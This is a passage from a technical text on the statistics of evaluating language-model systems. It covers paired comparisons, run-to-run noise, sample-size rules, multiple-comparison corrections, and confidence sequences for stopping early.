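or 27.2 points with 100 items. Testing each system on its own separate sample of 100 items would give 19.2 points. Hoeffding's bound is wider for the paired design because it allows for the worst case, in which A fails exactly where B succeeds.

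Real systems tend to fail on the same items, and methods based on the variance benefit from this. For two item means Y_A and Y_B,

Var(Y_A − Y_B) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B).

In the example, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points with pairing and 2.3 points if the evaluator ignores the covariance. If the variance of the paired differences were known to be the observed 0.018, Bennett's inequality would give a half-width of 6.1 points. The empirical Bernstein half-width is 24.6 points, because 100 items are too few to estimate the variance safely. The relative-entropy bound does not help either, because it requires rescaling the differences to lie between 0 and 1, which puts their average near ½, where the bound is almost the same as Hoeffding's.

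With one run per item, the evaluator can count the items that only one system fails and use these counts to get a guaranteed interval that benefits from pairing. The difference between the error rates equals the share of items that only A fails minus the share that only B fails. Suppose that in one sweep of the 100 items, three are failed only by A and none only by B. Clopper–Pearson intervals for the two shares, each at 97.5% confidence, put the difference between −3.8 and 9.4 percentage points. This interval is about a quarter as wide as Hoeffding's.

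*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons among five open-weight models. For the median comparison, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Even so, in 11 of the 40 comparisons the benchmark had too few questions to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. The 11 included all seven comparisons with differences of 2 points or less and none with differences above 5 points.

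### Run-to-run noise in paired comparisons

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. When the same items are hard for both systems, differences in item difficulty cancel, but the randomness in each system's runs does not. Wang calls the noise from the choice of questions *data noise* and the variation between repeated runs *prediction noise*. Wang measured both for all pairs of models on a range of benchmarks, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments.

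Prediction noise was larger than data noise on most benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, its standard error was about twice as large. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified comparison of two training runs that began from the same model, prediction noise was about six times as large as data noise. The difference between the two runs was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per question and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints.

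These ratios determine how much averaging can help. The table shows how much the standard error falls compared with a single run per item. The first row uses the median ratio that Zhou and colleagues found for single systems.

| Quantity | Three runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| One system's score on LeetCode problems | 9% | 14% |
| Difference between two models on MATH500 | 32% | 55% |
| Difference between two related training runs on SWE-bench Verified | 41% | 84% |

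For HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, Wang estimates that the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must be at least 12 points to be significant in an unpaired test with one run. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although the total was about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, so their results may understate the value of repeated runs at higher temperatures.

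An evaluator who estimates data noise from a few runs also has to subtract the prediction noise that remains in each item's average. In Wang's test with five runs per question, omitting this correction made the estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions does not reduce this error, because it is in the same direction on every question.

A model with a lower average can be more useful to users. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, but A is more useful if users can make many attempts and check the answers.

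### How many runs a given width requires

For a single system on a fixed list of items, Hoeffding's rule N ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²) requires about 4,600 runs for a 95% interval of ±2 points and 18,400 for ±1 point. On a suite of 100 items, that is 46 or 184 runs per item. Rules that use the variance require far fewer runs.

| Rule for a 95% interval | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one system | 4,600 runs | 18,400 runs |
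| Bennett, variance known to be 0.0475 | 1,000 runs | 3,700 runs |
| Normal approximation, 5% error rate | 460 runs | 1,800 runs |
| Normal approximation, within-item variance of 0.0133 | 130 runs | 510 runs |
| Hoeffding, difference on a fixed list | 9,200 runs per system | 36,900 runs per system |
| Hoeffding, paired difference on sampled items | 18,400 items | 73,800 items |

The evaluator must estimate the variance from an earlier model or a pilot, and the estimate may be wrong for the new system. If the evaluator uses it only for planning and reports a Clopper–Pearson interval, a wrong estimate makes the interval wider or narrower than planned but doesn't affect its coverage.

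An interval of ±2 points does not reliably detect a difference of 2 points. If the true difference is 2 points, the observed one will be smaller about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. Miller gives a rule for paired comparisons that allows for this. To detect a difference δ with power 1 − β, the evaluator needs

m = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/k_A + σ_B²/k_B)/δ²

items, where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two systems' error probabilities, σ_A² and σ_B² are their average within-item variances, and k_A and k_B are the numbers of runs per item. This extends the calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, which counts only noise between sweeps, to new items.

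With ω² = 1/9 and no noise between runs, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power requires 969 items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items and within-item variances of 1/6, increasing the runs per item from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. By the same formula, three runs would reduce it to 9.4 points, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

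Standard sample-size calculators can mislead here. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores. Comparing them requires 1,028 questions. Some common tools return the number for each group in an unpaired test. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation gives 515, half the correct number, because the calculation omits the second model's noise.

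### New items or more runs

To estimate the fixed-list error rate more precisely, the evaluator should add runs rather than new items, because new items would change the list. Only planned runs count toward the recorded-grid score. The framework of Cheng and colleagues divides a fixed budget between testing different items and repeating selected ones.

For the population error rate, the answer depends on prices. Let B be the variance of the error probabilities between items and W the average within-item variance. If a new item costs c_item to create and each run costs c_run, a fixed budget pays for a number of items proportional to 1/(c_item + k c_run). The variance of the score is therefore proportional to

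(B + W/k) × (c_item + k c_run).

Multiplying this out leaves one term that grows with k and one that shrinks with it. They balance at the optimum that Zhou and colleagues give:

k = √(W c_item/(B c_run)).

If new items are free apart from the runs, one run per item is best. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, W/B was about 0.28, so five runs are optimal when creating an item costs as much as 88 runs. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worthwhile only if an item costs more than about seven runs. Even if items cost ten times more than assumed, using five runs instead of the optimal sixteen widens the interval by only 1.3%.

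Comparing two systems justifies more runs per item than estimating one system's error rate. In the example suite, three runs per item are optimal for estimating A's error rate when a new item costs as much as 23 runs. For estimating the difference between A and B, three runs of each system per item are optimal when a new item costs about five times as much as running both systems once.

Messing tested ways to split an evaluation budget on MMLU, where items accounted for about 80% of the variance. One plan added items until the 200 available ran out, then added new wordings of the prompt. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. The plan also eventually had less error than using one prompt and one run per item, whose error stopped falling when there were no items left.

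These formulas do not apply to Hoeffding's interval for item means, which only new items can narrow.

### Many systems and subgroups

When an evaluator reports K intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is at most the sum of their individual chances of missing. This is the *union bound*. It justifies the Bonferroni correction, which allows each interval a miss probability of α/K so that the overall chance of a miss is at most α. The bound holds even when the results are dependent, so the systems can be tested on the same items.

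Hoeffding's half-width grows slowly with the number of systems, K, because it depends on K only through a logarithm. With 300 runs per system, the half-width rises from 7.8 percentage points for one system to 10.0 for ten and 11.8 for a hundred. At 95% confidence, making 40 comparisons instead of one exactly doubles the required number of runs, since ln(2 × 40/0.05) is twice ln(2/0.05). Kotawala's normal-theory calculation gives a similar factor of 2.11.

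Intervals for subgroups are much wider because each subgroup has less data. If the 100 items fall into ten equal categories, each category has 30 runs and a half-width of 31.6 points, or 24.8 points without the correction.

Picking the best system also requires a correction. If ten systems all have a 5% error rate on a fixed list, the lowest of their observed rates after 300 runs each will typically be about 3%. An ordinary interval around that rate assumes the evaluator chose that system in advance. Retesting the system on fresh runs avoids the problem.

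*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) estimates how far the best of eight models falls short of an ideal selector that answers correctly whenever any of the eight does. On 300 science questions, the observed shortfall was 9.7 points, with an ordinary 95% interval of 6.6 to 13.6 points. Using the union bound to combine Clopper–Pearson intervals for the selector and all eight models gave an interval more than twice as wide, from 1.6 to 18.1 points.

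### Stopping when the result looks clear

Evaluators often look at early results before deciding whether to continue. This saves runs, but an interval designed for a fixed number of runs then loses its guarantee.

Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks, and an evaluator runs it once on each new task until the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate falls below 10%. The evaluator would stop after 29 runs with no errors, 46 with one, 61 with two, or 76 with three.

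| Runs | Chance that the evaluator has already stopped and reported a limit that is too low |
|---|---|
| 29 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 10.3% |

The chance rises above 5% because the evaluator stops at the first favourable result and continues after every unfavourable one.

The effect is larger with many systems and many looks at the data. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items. With a single look at the end, standard 5% procedures wrongly ranked one model above another in 3% to 4% of simulations. With 200 looks, they made at least one such error in 30% to 51% of simulations.

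A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals that all contain their targets with probability at least 1 − α. The evaluator can then check the results after every run and stop for any reason.

Hoeffding's proof needs only one change to produce such a sequence. Let S_t be the number of errors in the first t runs. For any fixed u > 0, the quantity

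exp(u(S_t − E[S_t]) − u²t/8)

starts at 1, and each new run multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1. It therefore behaves like a bettor's wealth, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 2/α is at most α/2. The same argument applies to errors below the expected number. Solving for the error rate gives a half-width after t runs of

ln(2/α)/(ut) + u/8.

Choosing u = √(8 ln(2/α)/n) makes this equal to Hoeffding's ordinary half-width at a planned total of n runs. The table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points for n = 300. The last column uses a closed formula from Howard and colleagues, adapted to scores between 0 and 1:

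0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/t).

| Runs so far | Hoeffding, one look | Sequence planned for 300 runs | Sequence of Howard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 14.3 |
| 300 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

An evaluator who makes up to three sweeps of a 100-item suite can therefore check the results after each sweep and still report the usual Hoeffding interval at the end. However, the half-width of the planned sequence never falls below 3.9 points. The interval from Howard and colleagues' formula keeps shrinking as runs are added, and they recommend narrower versions that need a computer to calculate. One of these is at most twice as wide as a normal-approximation interval over a very wide range of sample sizes. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood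 ratio test* (2020) gives sequences that stay close to the Chernoff–Cramér bound between a minimum and a maximum number of runs chosen in advance.

On a fixed list, both sequences in the table cover the average error probability of the runs made so far. This average equals the fixed-list error rate after each complete sweep, but may differ from it partway through one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* avoids this restriction by choosing each question at random and correcting for the selection probabilities. The selection can favour questions predicted to be informative from earlier models' results, but uniform selection worked better in some of the paper's experiments. For a wider population, *CELEUS* (2026) divides α between uncertainty about the available pool of items and uncertainty about how well that pool represents the population.

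If the evaluator can schedule when to check the results, a group-sequential test is another option. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) compares two models after each batch of items using Pocock's method, which applies the same stricter cut-off at every check. With three equally spaced checks, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.29 standard errors. The cut-off relies on the normal approximation, so it is risky when errors are rare.

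*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian view, in which the stopping rule does not matter because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data. This is correct for coverage averaged over the prior, provided that the items come in random order and the system doesn't change. The Bayesian view does not guarantee coverage for a particular system. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior stops and passes the system as soon as the 95% credible upper limit on its error rate falls below 10%. A system with a 10% error rate then has a 5.2% chance of passing after 28 runs, and checking again after later runs increases that chance.

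Sequential methods also work for comparisons. *PACE* (2026) uses betting to decide whether an agent should accept a change to itself. It ignores items on which the old and new versions get the same result and bets that the new version will win most of the others. If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches the threshold, the agent rejects the change. For the comparisons Kotawala studied on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, a test that allowed looking at the results at any time needed 2.15 times as many questions as a test with a single planned look.

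Stopping early can avoid many of those extra runs. Khosravi and Huo bet on paired differences between all models and stop testing a model once the question about it is answered. In their simulation with 200 looks, this method produced a false ranking in only 1.6% of cases. On recorded MMLU results for 395 models, it needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine whether each model was in the top three, because most models were far from the boundary.
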